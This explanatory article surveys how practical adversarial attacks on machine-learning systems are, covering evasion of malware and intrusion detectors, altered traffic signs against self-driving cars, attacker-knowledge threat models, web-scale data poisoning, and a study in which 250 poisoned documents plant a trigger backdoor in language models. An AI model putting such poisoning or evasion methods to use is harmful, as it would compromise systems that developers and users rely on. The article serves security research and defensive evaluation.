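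The defence scrambles the bytes with one round of AES, a standard encryption method, before the model reads them. The 20% figure is for an attacker who trained 512 substitute models with different keys. An attacker with full access to the defended model could still succeed. Ordinary adversarial training was less attractive because it reduced accuracy on unaltered files, from 99% to 97% when training against changes of 10 bytes and to below 90% when training against 15. Google has deployed the new defence in Gmail.

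### Network traffic

Network intrusion detectors look for attacks in the traffic between computers. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026, first released in 2023) argues that gradient-based attacks rarely work against these detectors in practice.

Their main argument about realisability is that the features depend on one another. Suppose the detector in the ten-packet example lowers its suspicion score by 0.2 for each extra second of duration and raises it by 1 for each extra second of average gap. The impossible change to a duration of 12 seconds and an average gap of 0.8 seconds would lower the score by 0.8. Stretching the actual traffic to 12 seconds increases the average gap to 1.33 seconds, so the score falls by only about 0.27. Cutting the average gap to 0.8 seconds shortens the duration to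 7.2 seconds, so the score rises by 0.16.

The attacker can't control some features, such as how many packets the target sends back. Others have only a few valid values. The destination won't accept a packet with a false length in its header, and altering a packet's contents may destroy the malicious command they carry. The attacker also needs to know which features the detector uses. elShehaby and Matrawy support these points with reasoning and earlier literature, but didn't test them on live traffic.

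Some published evasion attacks keep the network traffic working. One adds between 1 and 100 random bytes to certain packets and recalculates the checksums, the numbers that receivers use to detect damaged data. Another changes only the timing, the number of packets and the number of bytes, all of which the sender controls. Dependencies between features therefore limit the attacker's choices but don't eliminate them. However, a sender who adds bytes without knowing how the detector works may make the traffic easier to detect.

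What elShehaby and Matrawy did test was the effect of retraining. They built three detectors, trained them on a public dataset from 2018 and retrained them each day on a sample of all the data so far. They then used gradients from the first day to attack all three days' models. These are some of the accuracies:

| Detector and attack | No attack | Same day | One day later | Two days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
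| Linear classifier, fast gradient sign method | 99.8% | 15.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Simple neural network, fast gradient sign method | 99.7% | 75.6% | 93.8% | 96.6% |
| Convolutional network, projected gradient descent | 99.7% | 58.4% | 93.0% | 97.1% |

The old attacks lost most of their effect after a single retraining, even though the new training data contained no adversarial examples. However, the experiment let the attacker edit the features directly, which the paper says outsiders can't do. It therefore measures how quickly an attacker's knowledge goes out of date but doesn't test whether the attacker could produce the traffic.

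Three days of data also give only weak support for a general claim. Attacks on images often transfer between separately trained models, so it is surprising that one retraining had such a large effect here. The benefit may be smaller where each day's traffic resembles the last. Retraining would do little against an attacker who adds random bytes, because that attack doesn't use the model's gradients.

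elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) repeat the claim of impracticality in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, but the experiments there address a different question. They compared about 2,200 model configurations to see which designs best resist gradient attacks, again with an attacker who can edit the features freely. A network with one hidden layer and 30 features did better than deeper networks that had 123 features and adversarial training. At the largest budget, attacks fooled the small network less than 30% of the time and the deeper ones more than 50% of the time.

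This experiment is a sensitivity analysis of the detectors, and even as one it should be read with some caution. The small network used ReLU, a function that outputs zero for any negative input, and elShehaby and Matrawy credit the network's advantage largely to those zeros hiding the gradient from the attacker. All the attacks in the experiment used gradients, but Uesato and colleagues had shown that image defences that hide gradients can collapse against attacks that don't need them.

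The claim that gradient attacks are impractical against intrusion detectors is therefore plausible, but neither paper tests it directly. A direct test would send altered malicious traffic through a working network and check whether the detector misses it and whether it still causes damage.

### From a printed sign to a moving car

On the road, the attacker changes a physical object, and a camera produces the model's input. The altered pattern has to still work after printing, in changing light and at a range of distances and angles. RP2, an attack from 2018, used stickers to hide stop signs from an object detector, with a reported success rate of about 63.5% at distances of up to 30 feet. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial classifier, using altered speed limit signs.

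Most such tests, including some recent ones, measure how often the recogniser misreads an image. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), for example, describes altered signs printed on A4 paper, much smaller than real signs, and photographed from several distances and angles.

A self-driving car's software controls stopping based on objects it tracks from frame to frame, and it typically drops an object only after failing to detect it several times in a row. Suppose an attack hides a stop sign in 70% of frames, independently. The chance of hiding it in six particular frames in a row is 0.7^6, or about 12%. For forty frames, it is less than one in a million. Real errors tend to come in runs, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they show how an attack can succeed in most frames without changing the car's behaviour.

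An attack that hides a stop sign from a car must also work at the right distance. At 30 miles per hour, a car needs about 15 metres to brake. The attack fails if it hides the sign only at 8 metres, when the car has already started to stop, or only at 40 metres, when the car can still detect the sign at 20.

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested physical adversarial examples using full-size printed stop signs. The researchers filmed the signs from 45 metres down to 4 metres and measured how often four detectors recognised them at each distance. They then fed these detection rates into a driving simulator with software for tracking, planning and braking.

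The most effective existing attack hid the sign from its detector 71.2% of the time. Yet none of them made the simulated car run a stop sign at any speed at which it stopped for an unaltered one. With one attack, for example, the detector still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, just before a car travelling at 30 miles per hour had to brake.

The 71.2% figure is misleading because the attack targeted YOLO v2, an older detector that never recognised even the unaltered sign from more than 20 metres away. Its miss rate on the unaltered sign, averaged over distance in the same way, was about 66%, so the stickers accounted for only about 5 percentage points of the attack's apparent success.

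Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks for a moving car. Attackers usually search for a pattern that works on average over many sign sizes, and earlier attacks had given each size equal weight. But a car at constant speed takes twice as long to go from 40 metres to 20 as from 20 to 10, while the sign doubles in apparent size both times. Most frames therefore show a small sign, with the number of frames at size s proportional to 1/s². The new attacks weighted the sizes accordingly and concentrated on the distances between where the detector can first see the sign and where the car must brake.

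| Attack and detector | Speed (mph) | Stop signs run, original attack | Stop signs run, redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLO v2 | 25 | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, a 2022 attack, on YOLO v3 | 25 | 0% | 40% |
| FTE on YOLO v3 | 30 | 0% | 100% |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 25 | 0% | 10% |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 30 | 0% | 80% |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 35 | 0% | 100% |

Each figure comes from ten simulated runs. The earlier attacks therefore failed partly because of how they were designed, and tracking alone is not a reliable defence. The car's software settings also matter. Across six combinations of tracking and braking settings at 35 miles per hour, the original FTE attack caused violations in about 18% of runs, and the redesigned one in about 98%.

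One older attack, which used a patterned T-shirt to hide a pedestrian, worked without any redesign. The simulated car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs on average, but never at 25 miles per hour with either of the two newer detectors. Redesigning the shirt raised the average collision rate to about 82%.

### Tests on cars people can buy

Commercial sign recognition is harder to attack because manufacturers don't publish their models. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried three published attacks on four production cars. They prepared each attack on two substitute models and tested it on every stop sign or 25 mph speed limit function in the cars, giving 30 combinations of attack, model and function.

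Only two combinations worked. Both hid a stop sign from the same car in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas in the original papers the attacks had an average success rate of 51.6% on models they hadn't been prepared for. So a published attack can reliably defeat a function in a car on sale, but its success on research models is a poor guide to which cars, if any, it will work on.

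Three of the four cars also kept signs in memory. The researchers showed a parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove the car past the spot. The car still behaved as if the sign were there.

This memory affects hiding a sign and faking one in opposite ways. Suppose the car gets n separate chances to recognise a sign, and the attack succeeds at each with probability p. Then

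chance of hiding a real sign = p^n

chance of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of five attempts has a 0.5 chance of success, the attacker hides a real sign about 3% of the time, because all five must succeed, and makes a false one appear about 97% of the time, because one success is enough. When the researchers accounted for the system's memory of earlier detections, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from an apparent 50% to 90% or so to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

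Memory can't be the whole reason the attacks failed on the production cars. The one car without memory resisted all six attacks on its stop sign function, and the car that two attacks fooled had memory. Many of the attacks probably didn't transfer to the manufacturers' models. The low speed may also have helped the cars. The researchers drove at 5 miles per hour for safety, and at that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign. At 25 miles per hour it takes about 4.5 seconds, so it has fewer chances to recognise the sign.

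A later test fits the prediction that false signs are easier. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes altered signs that made production cars display a 5 km/h speed limit or a warning about children crossing. The attack succeeded in 97% of runs overall, with ten runs for each scenario. A plain copy of the speed limit sign would presumably have the same effect, just as knocking over a stop sign hides it from every model. An attacker has reason to use the special pattern only if people mustn't recognise the false sign. In both studies of production cars, the researchers judged success by what the car displayed, but a wrong number on a dashboard endangers someone only if the driver or the car acts on it.

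## What the attacker can know, query and alter

Car makers don't publish their sign-recognition models, which is probably one reason most published attacks failed on production cars. Researchers disagree about whether a security test should count this kind of secrecy in a defence's favour.

### How much knowledge to assume

The argument against giving a defense credit for secrecy comes from cryptography. In the nineteenth century, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designs tend to leak, and replacing a key is much easier than replacing a design.

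In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which predates the taxonomy of the same name, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) apply Kerckhoffs' principle to machine learning, writing that security shouldn't rely on "unrealistic expectations of secrecy". They also warn against assuming that the attacker knows too much. An attacker who knows the learning algorithm, the features and all the data can rebuild the classifier exactly and design the best possible attack on it. If no real attacker could learn that much, a test that assumes this knowledge may be too pessimistic.

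They therefore consider each kind of knowledge separately. Like cryptographers, they assume that the attacker knows the algorithm. A designer might keep the features secret, but many tasks have standard features, and attackers can often approximate unusual ones. The data can most plausibly be kept secret, since organisations often protect it for other reasons. Even so, a spammer knows roughly which words are common in email and exactly what spam they have sent.

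Huang and colleagues also varied the attacker's knowledge in experiments. One target was a detector that learned the normal pattern of traffic on a large network to spot floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a service. The attacker sent extra traffic during training to make a later flood look normal. An attacker who could see the traffic at only one entry point raised the share of undetected floods from 3.67% to 28% while increasing average traffic by 10%. Another simulated attacker knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic. Huang and colleagues called this impossible in practice and included it to find the limits of the attack.

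Much of the disagreement goes away if researchers separate how well a defence works against attackers who know its design from how likely attackers are to know it. Suppose defence A lets through 5% of attacks from attackers who don't know its design and 60% from those who do, while defence B lets through 10% and 20%.

| Share of attackers who know the design | Attacks that get past A | Attacks that get past B |
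|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 10% |
| 1% | 5.6% | 10.1% |
| 20% | 16% | 12% |
| 100% | 60% | 20% |

Defence B does better when tested against attackers who know the design fully, and defence A does better against attackers who don't know it at all. In deployment, A is better as long as fewer than one in nine attackers know the design. Both tests are valid, but choosing a defence also requires an estimate of what share of attackers will learn the design, and people can reasonably disagree about that.

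The estimate can also go out of date quickly, because attackers can share what they learn. *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who queries a model until they find one adversarial example. The attacker usually discards the model's other answers, but could sell them to someone who wants to copy the model.

Apruzzese and colleagues think researchers are right to test against attackers with perfect knowledge, but companies can reasonably deal with more common threats first. They also defend research on defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, though some people consider such research a breach of Kerckhoffs' principle.

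The principle covers only what attackers know. It justifies assuming that an attacker knows how an intrusion detector works, but not that the attacker can set every feature of the traffic to any value. It also allows a defence to have a secret key, like the one Google added to Gmail's file-type model. Secret training data is a poor substitute for a key because it is hard to replace after a leak.

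### Open, closed and invisible systems

What attackers can learn depends partly on how much of a system they can see. Apruzzese and colleagues call an ML system open if its code is public, as with the driving software OpenPilot and the language model GPT-2. Users of a closed system, such as Google Translate, can send inputs and see outputs but can't inspect the code. The provider may also charge for queries or limit their number.

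An invisible system runs in the background, and only its administrators control it. A company's network monitor, for example, might alert an analyst, who blocks a computer the next day. The computer's user may not know that the monitor exists, let alone which action triggered the alert.

People can have different levels of access to the same software. The pill seller can download SpamBayes but can't see how the company's copy scores an advertisement. Developers may also wrongly believe that outsiders can't access their model. A 2021 study by Sun and others, cited by Apruzzese and colleagues, found that 41% of the mobile apps using machine learning did nothing to protect their models.

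An attacker can also know the model without knowing the rest of the system. Many systems shrink an image before a model classifies it, and Xiao and others designed images that turn into a different picture when shrunk. The model correctly labels the picture it receives, but that label is wrong for the original image, so someone who studied only the model would miss the attack.

### Facebook's four layers

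Suppose a spammer wants to post a pornographic image on Facebook to get people to click a link. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company, describe four layers of defence against such a post. Many papers on evasion assume instead that a single classifier examines the post and that the spammer immediately sees whether it passed.

| Layer | What it looks for | Example |
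|---|---|---|
| Automation | Actions by software instead of a person | A script that posts hundreds of images |
| Access | Accounts or permissions obtained illegitimately | A fake or stolen account |
| Activity | Behaviour unlike that of normal users | Posting unusually fast |
| Application | Content that Facebook bans | Nudity or hate speech |

Only the application layer evaluates the image, and it is the last line of defence. If the other layers work well, most of what reaches it comes from real users posting on a small scale.

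A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer of Facebook's defenses was responsible. The image may have been too explicit, or the account may have looked fake. A successful post is also hard to interpret, because Facebook sometimes waits before acting on a detection. At other times it removes the post, bans the user or shows a CAPTCHA, a test to tell people from software. The layers also share information, so an account that looks slightly suspicious may get a lower posting limit without being blocked. The same image can therefore get different responses at different times.

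This means the spammer needs several posts to test each image. Suppose the other layers block 30% of the spammer's posts for reasons unrelated to the image. A single block is then weak evidence that the classifier caught the image. Three blocks in a row would happen for unrelated reasons only 2.7% of the time (0.3^3), so the spammer could post each version three times. But the blocks aren't really independent, since each one may make the account look more suspicious.

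Lowd and Meek's attack on a naive Bayes spam filter needed a median of 261,000 queries, each with a reliable answer. If a spammer needed that many for Facebook and each account could safely make 50 posts a day, the attack would take 52 days with 100 accounts. Posting every version three times would take 157 days. The queries would also expose the spammer, because the access and activity layers check for one person running many accounts that post near-identical images.

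These obstacles matter much less to an attacker who doesn't need to experiment. Someone who posts one image from a genuine account mainly has to get past the application layer. Apruzzese and colleagues also caution that simple tricks can still defeat a complex system.

### What access companies report

Facebook is only one company, and an unusually large one. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry. They asked what outsiders (anyone except employees and clients) could access in one of each respondent's projects, then compared the answers with the access that six kinds of attack require.

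| Attack | Attacker's aim | Access needed | Respondents reporting this access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Make the model less accurate | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Make the model misbehave when an input contains a chosen trigger | Training data and queries | 4.7% |
| Evasion, with access to the model | Get a wrong answer | Model and queries | 4.1% |
| Evasion, without access to the model | Get a wrong answer | Queries, usually with outputs | 34.6% |
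| Model stealing | Copy what the model does | Queries and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Find out whether a record was in the training data | Queries and outputs | 37.3% |
| Attribute inference | Learn general properties of the training data | The model's internal weights | 4.8% |

Every threat model matched some projects, but few projects gave outsiders the training data or the model itself. The largest group of respondents, 32.8%, let outsiders only send inputs and see outputs. Another 25.1% gave outsiders no access at all.

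Grosse and colleagues concluded that researchers often assume too much access. In 13 of 16 poisoning papers covered by an earlier survey, the attacks altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, and in the other three they altered more. In eight of 11 papers on evasion by querying, the attacks needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Only 4.8% of respondents reported a limit in that range, while about 16% allowed fewer than 100 queries and about 16% allowed any number.

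The mismatch in queries is less serious than it looks, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works wherever the limit is higher, as it was for about 24% of respondents. Even an attack that needed only a handful of queries would work for at most 44%.

The figures for direct access also understate the opportunities for poisoning. Most respondents, 71.6%, said outsiders couldn't access their training data. But at least 42% of this group took some of the data from public sources, where an outsider might have altered it earlier. Nearly half of all respondents started from someone else's model and trained it further, so an attacker could have planted a backdoor in the original model.

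The survey's smallest percentages represent very few people (4.1% of 271 is 11). Grosse and colleagues estimate a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, but their sample wasn't random, because they recruited through personal contacts, social media and online communities. It leaned towards Europe and left out people who said they worked only with tools like ChatGPT. Respondents could report only the access they knew about, so the true exposure may be greater.

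### Practising on a substitute model

In 7.4% of the surveyed projects, outsiders could send inputs but couldn't see the outputs. An attacker in this position can prepare a transfer attack on a substitute model, but first has to decide how to build that model.

When Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) tried to test models run by large technology companies for *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, they needed data to train a substitute model but did not know what data the companies had used. They noticed that most experiments avoid this problem by giving the attacker and the target the same data.

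The DUMB framework covers three differences between the attacker's substitute model and the target model: the source of the data, the architecture, and the class balance, or how many training examples belong to each class. The two models can match or differ on each, which gives eight combinations. A real attacker usually doesn't know which combination applies.

Alecci and colleagues collected photographs from Bing and Google for three tasks: telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. They trained 72 models, using three architectures and class balances from 50:50 to 20:80. They ran nearly 13,000 tests with seven standard attacks and six simple changes, such as blurring the image or covering part of it with a black square.

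The standard attacks did much better when the substitute and the target had the same architecture, and almost always failed otherwise. The best attack, which was designed to transfer, still fooled nearly all the models in four of the eight combinations on the men and women task.

Attacks also transferred better when the models were less accurate. They transferred poorly when the task was to tell bicycles from motorbikes, which the models almost never confused, and best when it was to tell men from women, the hardest of the three tasks. This is a concern for security because many real detectors work on difficult problems, but three tasks are too few to show that accuracy was the cause.

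When one class made up only 20% of the target's training data, an attacker could easily disguise its members as the other class, but disguising members of the other class as the rare one was very hard. If the same holds for malware detectors, malware would be easier to disguise as harmless software when it is rare in the training data.

The evidence about data sources is weaker. Alecci and colleagues tested this factor separately by comparing attacks from Bing-trained models on Google-trained models with attacks in the other direction. The results differed, but the data sources were mismatched in both directions, so the comparison can't measure how much the mismatch reduced success.

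The simple changes used no information about the model, yet they beat the standard attacks in about a quarter of the comparisons, mostly when the architectures differed. The black square worked best, but it also altered the images most. An attacker who knows little about the target may do as well with an obvious change as with a calculated one. The experiment allowed heavy distortion throughout, so it doesn't show how well subtle changes transfer.

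Even a low transfer rate can be enough for an attacker who loses little when an attempt fails, but attempts prepared on the same substitute model will often fail for the same reason.

An attacker who can query the target can train a substitute on its answers. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, distinguish two ways of judging the result:

fidelity = share of test inputs on which the substitute and the target give the same answer

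transferability = share of adversarial examples for the substitute that also fool the target

Suppose a substitute model agrees with the target on 95 of 100 ordinary photographs, but only 10 of 50 adversarial examples made using it fool the target. Its fidelity is 95% and its transferability is 20%. It would be useful to someone who wants to avoid paying for the original, but much less useful for preparing attacks.

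### What "black-box" has meant

The usual labels for an attacker's knowledge don't settle any of these details. Apruzzese and colleagues compared definitions in papers on evasion and found that they contradict one another. These examples come from papers by Co, Shan, Hui, Suya, Xiao and their respective colleagues:

| Paper | Label | Knowledge of the model | Knowledge of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
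| Co | White-box | Complete | Has the training data |
| Shan | White-box | Complete | Doesn't have the training data |
| Hui | Grey-box | Almost complete | Doesn't have the training data |
| Co | Black-box | None | Has no data for a substitute |
| Suya | Black-box | Doesn't know its parameters | Has ready-made models for the same task, possibly trained on similar data |
| Xiao | Black-box | Doesn't know the model | Uses a substitute trained on the same data |

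Hui's grey-box attacker is nearly the same as Shan's white-box attacker. The black-box attackers range from someone with nothing to work from to someone with a substitute model trained on the target's data. A "black-box" attack with a high success rate may therefore be useless to an attacker who can't get that data.

It is also often unclear what the box contains. Some papers use "white-box" for an attacker who knows the model but may know nothing about the rest of the system. The word "access" is similarly ambiguous. One paper described its attacker, in a single sentence, as having no access to the target model and having access to it through an API, a service that answers queries.

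Apruzzese and colleagues recommend dropping terms such as "white-box" and "black-box" and instead describing the attacker's knowledge of each component as perfect, limited or zero. Researchers should also state what the attacker can read and change, and whether a query returns only a label or a full set of scores.

Even a clearly stated threat model may not match the experiment. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and found that only a small fraction stated a threat model explicitly, and that some of those tested a different one. For most of the papers, they had to work out the attacker's knowledge from the experiments.

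### Who can alter the training data

The feasibility of a poisoning attack depends on how much data the attacker must alter and who can alter it. In Nelson and colleagues' attack on SpamBayes, the attacker needed to control 1% of the training data, or about 100 messages out of 10,000, which anyone who can send email can supply.

The attacker also needs the recipient to give the messages the label that the attack requires. Huang and colleagues thought people could easily be led to mark a strange message full of ordinary words as spam, but would seldom mark an advertisement as legitimate, so they chose an attack that needed only the first mistake. On a public webmail service, the attacker could open accounts and label messages dishonestly, which would make other attacks possible.

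It was long unclear how an attacker could add data to a large training set collected from the web. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, noted that hundreds of papers had assumed this was possible. They studied datasets that consist of captions and the web addresses of images. Each user downloads the images later, by which time some of the domain names have expired and are for sale. Whoever buys a domain controls the images that future users download from it.

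"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its 400 million images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of ten datasets. Some published attacks need control of only 0.01% of the training data, although the one the paper cites for this figure also lets the attacker change the captions, which a buyer of domain names can't do.

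Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but people often train models on copies of the site that Wikipedia makes on a predictable schedule. A harmful edit saved just before a copy is made can stay in that copy permanently. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2023 study's estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text this way. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical dataset for training language models.

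Both weaknesses have remedies that take fairly little effort. The publisher of an image dataset can include a digital fingerprint of each file, so that users can detect a replacement. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets added fingerprints after Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues contacted them. However, checking fingerprints also rules out images with harmless changes, such as resizing. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying pages in a random order or waiting for editors to undo bad changes. They knew of no real poisoning attack on a web-scale dataset.

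In federated learning, many devices help to train a shared model without sharing their data, so an attacker has to control some of the devices to poison the model. *Back to the Drawing Board*, a 2021 paper, critically evaluates poisoning attacks on production systems. Ten compromised devices make up 10% of a laboratory test with 100 devices, but an attacker would need ten million to control 10% of a production service with 100 million users.

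### When the number matters more than the share

The amount of text used to train language models seemed to offer similar protection. Earlier work had poisoned 0.1% of a model's training text. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used.

Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to teach a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The attack worked at every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the larger models were trained on proportionally more text; it didn't with only 100 documents. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

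This may be because larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the extra clean text. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests when they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

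If this holds more widely, percentages are the wrong way to judge how exposed a language model is. A developer who takes 1% of a million training documents from public sources still uses 10,000 public documents, far more than 250. As a dataset grows, attackers would also have more places to insert documents without needing to insert more.

The experiments don't show that 250 web pages could compromise a commercial chatbot. The largest model was small compared with today's leading systems, and the planted behaviours were simple. Souly and colleagues placed the documents directly in the training data, whereas an outsider would have to get them past the developer's filters. They also didn't test whether backdoors planted in early training survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, and the evidence from earlier studies is unclear. In a related test, a trigger made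 a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

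## Whether the attack is worth its cost

Someone who could slip 250 poisoned documents into a model's training data would still need a reason to do it. Attackers who want money have to weigh what an attack is likely to earn against what it costs and against their other options.

### Profit and the next best option

The basic sum is

expected profit = probability of success × benefit − cost

Dalvi and colleagues' simulated spammer made this calculation for each message, but could choose only among ways of disguising it. A real attacker can also switch to a different method, so a profitable attack is worth making only if it earns more than the best alternative.

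Suppose a phisher copies a bank's login page, and each copy that gets past a detector earns $100 on average. The phisher can either use an optimisation program to find changes that fool the detector or simply blur the bank's logo.

| Page | Probability of success | Cost | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised page | 0.9 | $60 | $30 |
| Blurred logo | 0.4 | $2 | $38 |
| Optimised page, with better tools | 0.9 | $10 | $80 |

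The optimised page costs $60 and gets through more than twice as often as the page with the blurred logo. It makes a profit, but the blurred page still earns more. The higher success rate is worth 0.5 × $100 = $50, so the optimised page is the better choice only if its extra cost is below $50. Better tools that cut its cost to $10 would make it the better choice.

A richer victim would also change the phisher's choice. The two methods earn the same when a success is worth $116, and above that the optimised page earns more, even at $60. An attack that isn't worth its cost against ordinary bank customers may therefore be worth it against a company's finance department.

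An improvement in the detector might also make the sophisticated attack the better choice. If the detector learns to recognise blurred logos and their success rate falls to 0.2, blurring earns only $18, and the phisher switches to the optimised page. The improvement still helps, since the phisher's best profit falls from $38 to $30.

### What belongs in the cost

Of the 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, 27% didn't mention cost. Most of the others tried to measure it but often left out people's time and expertise.

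Computing time may be a small part of an attack's cost. In a 2022 online discussion reproduced in the review, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said that the main expense in evading malware detectors is engineering a tool whose outputs vary and share no obvious marks. He bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if someone used them at scale, and that the attacker would then have to rewrite the tool. Battista Biggio replied that the attacks make legitimate changes to files and help reveal blind spots. Apruzzese and colleagues think both had a point, because Berlin had large-scale attacks in mind and many research papers are about subtle ones.

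Quick blocking can make the phisher's tool unprofitable. Suppose the tool costs $3,000 to build and $10 per page to run. If each optimised page earns $42 more after running costs than a page with a blurred logo, the tool pays for itself after 72 pages. If the detector's owner learns to block its output after 50, the phisher would have made more money with blurred logos.

Attackers also need resources to get access to a model. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that researchers judge attacks more leniently than defences. A defence has to withstand an attacker with full access to the model, but few reviewers ask how an attacker would get that access.

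In one published attack, a hospital employee looks at a patient's record and hides this from a model that flags improper access. The employee needs to know the model and at least part of the hospital's access log. Knowing 30% of one week's log of about 82,500 requests would mean knowing roughly 24,700 requests. A doctor seeing 20 patients a day would know about 140 from their own work, plus any they saw colleagues make. Someone in the IT department might have the model and the whole log, but could probably bypass the model altogether.

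A published success rate for a multi-step attack usually covers only the last step. If an attacker has a 20% chance of obtaining the model, then a 50% chance of preparing the attack unnoticed, and then a 90% chance of fooling the model, the whole attempt has a 9% chance of success.

### The defender's calculation

Apruzzese and colleagues want threat models to include costs for both the attacker and the defender. Their scheme starts with the attacker's costs and benefits and ends with deciding whether to build a defence.

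| Question | What to compare | Strongest case for "yes" | Strongest case for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an attack likely? | The attacker's benefit and cost | High benefit, low cost | Low benefit, high cost |
| Is the risk high? | Likelihood and damage | Both high | Both low |
| Is a defence worthwhile? | Risk and the cost of the defence | High risk, low cost | Low risk, high cost |

The scheme gives no firm answer when an attack is likely but does little damage, or is unlikely but does a lot. Estimating the average yearly loss helps in these cases. Ten attacks a year that each do $1,000 of damage cost $10,000 a year. A 1% yearly chance of an attack that does $1 million of damage costs the same on average. A defence that halves either risk is worth up to $5,000 a year, or more in the second case if the large loss would bankrupt the company.

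Defenders are sometimes better off leaving a gap. Facebook's activity checks can miss a spammer who posts rarely and carefully imitates a normal user. Apruzzese and colleagues consider this acceptable because one spam post earns very little, so few spammers would go to that much trouble.

The attacker's gain may also differ from the defender's loss. Suppose ransomware gets past a malware detector and locks a customer's files. If the customer pays, the attacker gains what the customer loses, but the detector's maker may lose almost nothing because its contract or insurance protects it. If the customer refuses, the attacker earns nothing, but the customer still has to recover the files, and the detector's maker may earn a fee for helping. The company best placed to improve the detector may therefore have less reason to do so than its customers would like.

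### Four perfect scores

Many studies measure an attack's cost by the number of queries it makes. A 2021 phishing contest shows that this measure can be incomplete.

The organisers gave contestants ten phishing pages and seven detectors. Contestants had to change each page's code so that it looked the same in a browser but every detector gave it a phishing probability below 0.1. They couldn't see inside the detectors, but each query returned a probability. Ties went to whoever had used fewer queries. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors:

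| Place | Queries | Day of final submission |
|---|---|---|
| First | 320 | 42 |
| Second | 343 | 41 |
| Third | 608 | 12 |
| Fourth | 9,982 | 42 |

The winner's attack used the fewest queries, about half as many as the third-placed attack. But the winner was a team of two that finished on the last day of the contest, whereas one person working alone had produced the third-placed attack by day 12. Counted in calendar days, the winning attack took 84 person-days, seven times as many as the 12 for the third-placed attack. Nobody recorded the hours worked, and the winners may have done little before their first submission on day 31.

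The public leaderboard also helped the later teams. Once the third-placed contestant had finished, everyone knew they had to beat 608 queries. The winners said they had considered using many queries to copy the detectors, but gave up the idea when they saw how few the leader had used. They relied instead on detailed knowledge of web pages. The fourth-placed team apparently automated its attack, which used far more queries but probably less human effort.

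If an attacker values an hour's work at $50 and a query at one cent, an attack that takes 320 queries and 40 hours costs about $2,003, while one that takes 9,982 queries and 10 hours costs about $600. The hours are invented, but the example shows how an attack with about thirty times as many queries could be cheaper.

Query counts matter more when the target monitors queries. If each query has a 0.1% chance of getting the attacker blocked, the chance of finishing without a block is 0.999 raised to the number of queries, or about 73% for 320 queries, 54% for 608 and less than 0.01% for 9,982. A study should report both queries and human effort, because how much each one matters relative to the other depends on the target.

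### When a hardened model pays

Goodfellow's advice to consider how often an attacker will be present can be turned into a formula. Suppose attackers have altered a share q of a model's inputs. Hardening the model lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs by L percentage points and raises its accuracy on attacked inputs by G. It improves overall accuracy if the gain outweighs the loss:

q × G > (1 − q) × L, which means q > L / (L + G)

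An ordinary model might have 76% accuracy on clean inputs and 4% on attacked ones, and a hardened model 72% and 40%. Hardening then loses 4 points on clean inputs (L) and gains 36 on attacked ones (G), so the models break even when 4/40, or 10%, of inputs are attacked. At that share both are right 68.8% of the time. Below it, the ordinary model does better.

This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. If an error on an attacked input does k times as much harm as one on any other input, the break-even share becomes L / (L + kG). With k = 10, it falls from 10% to about 1.1%.

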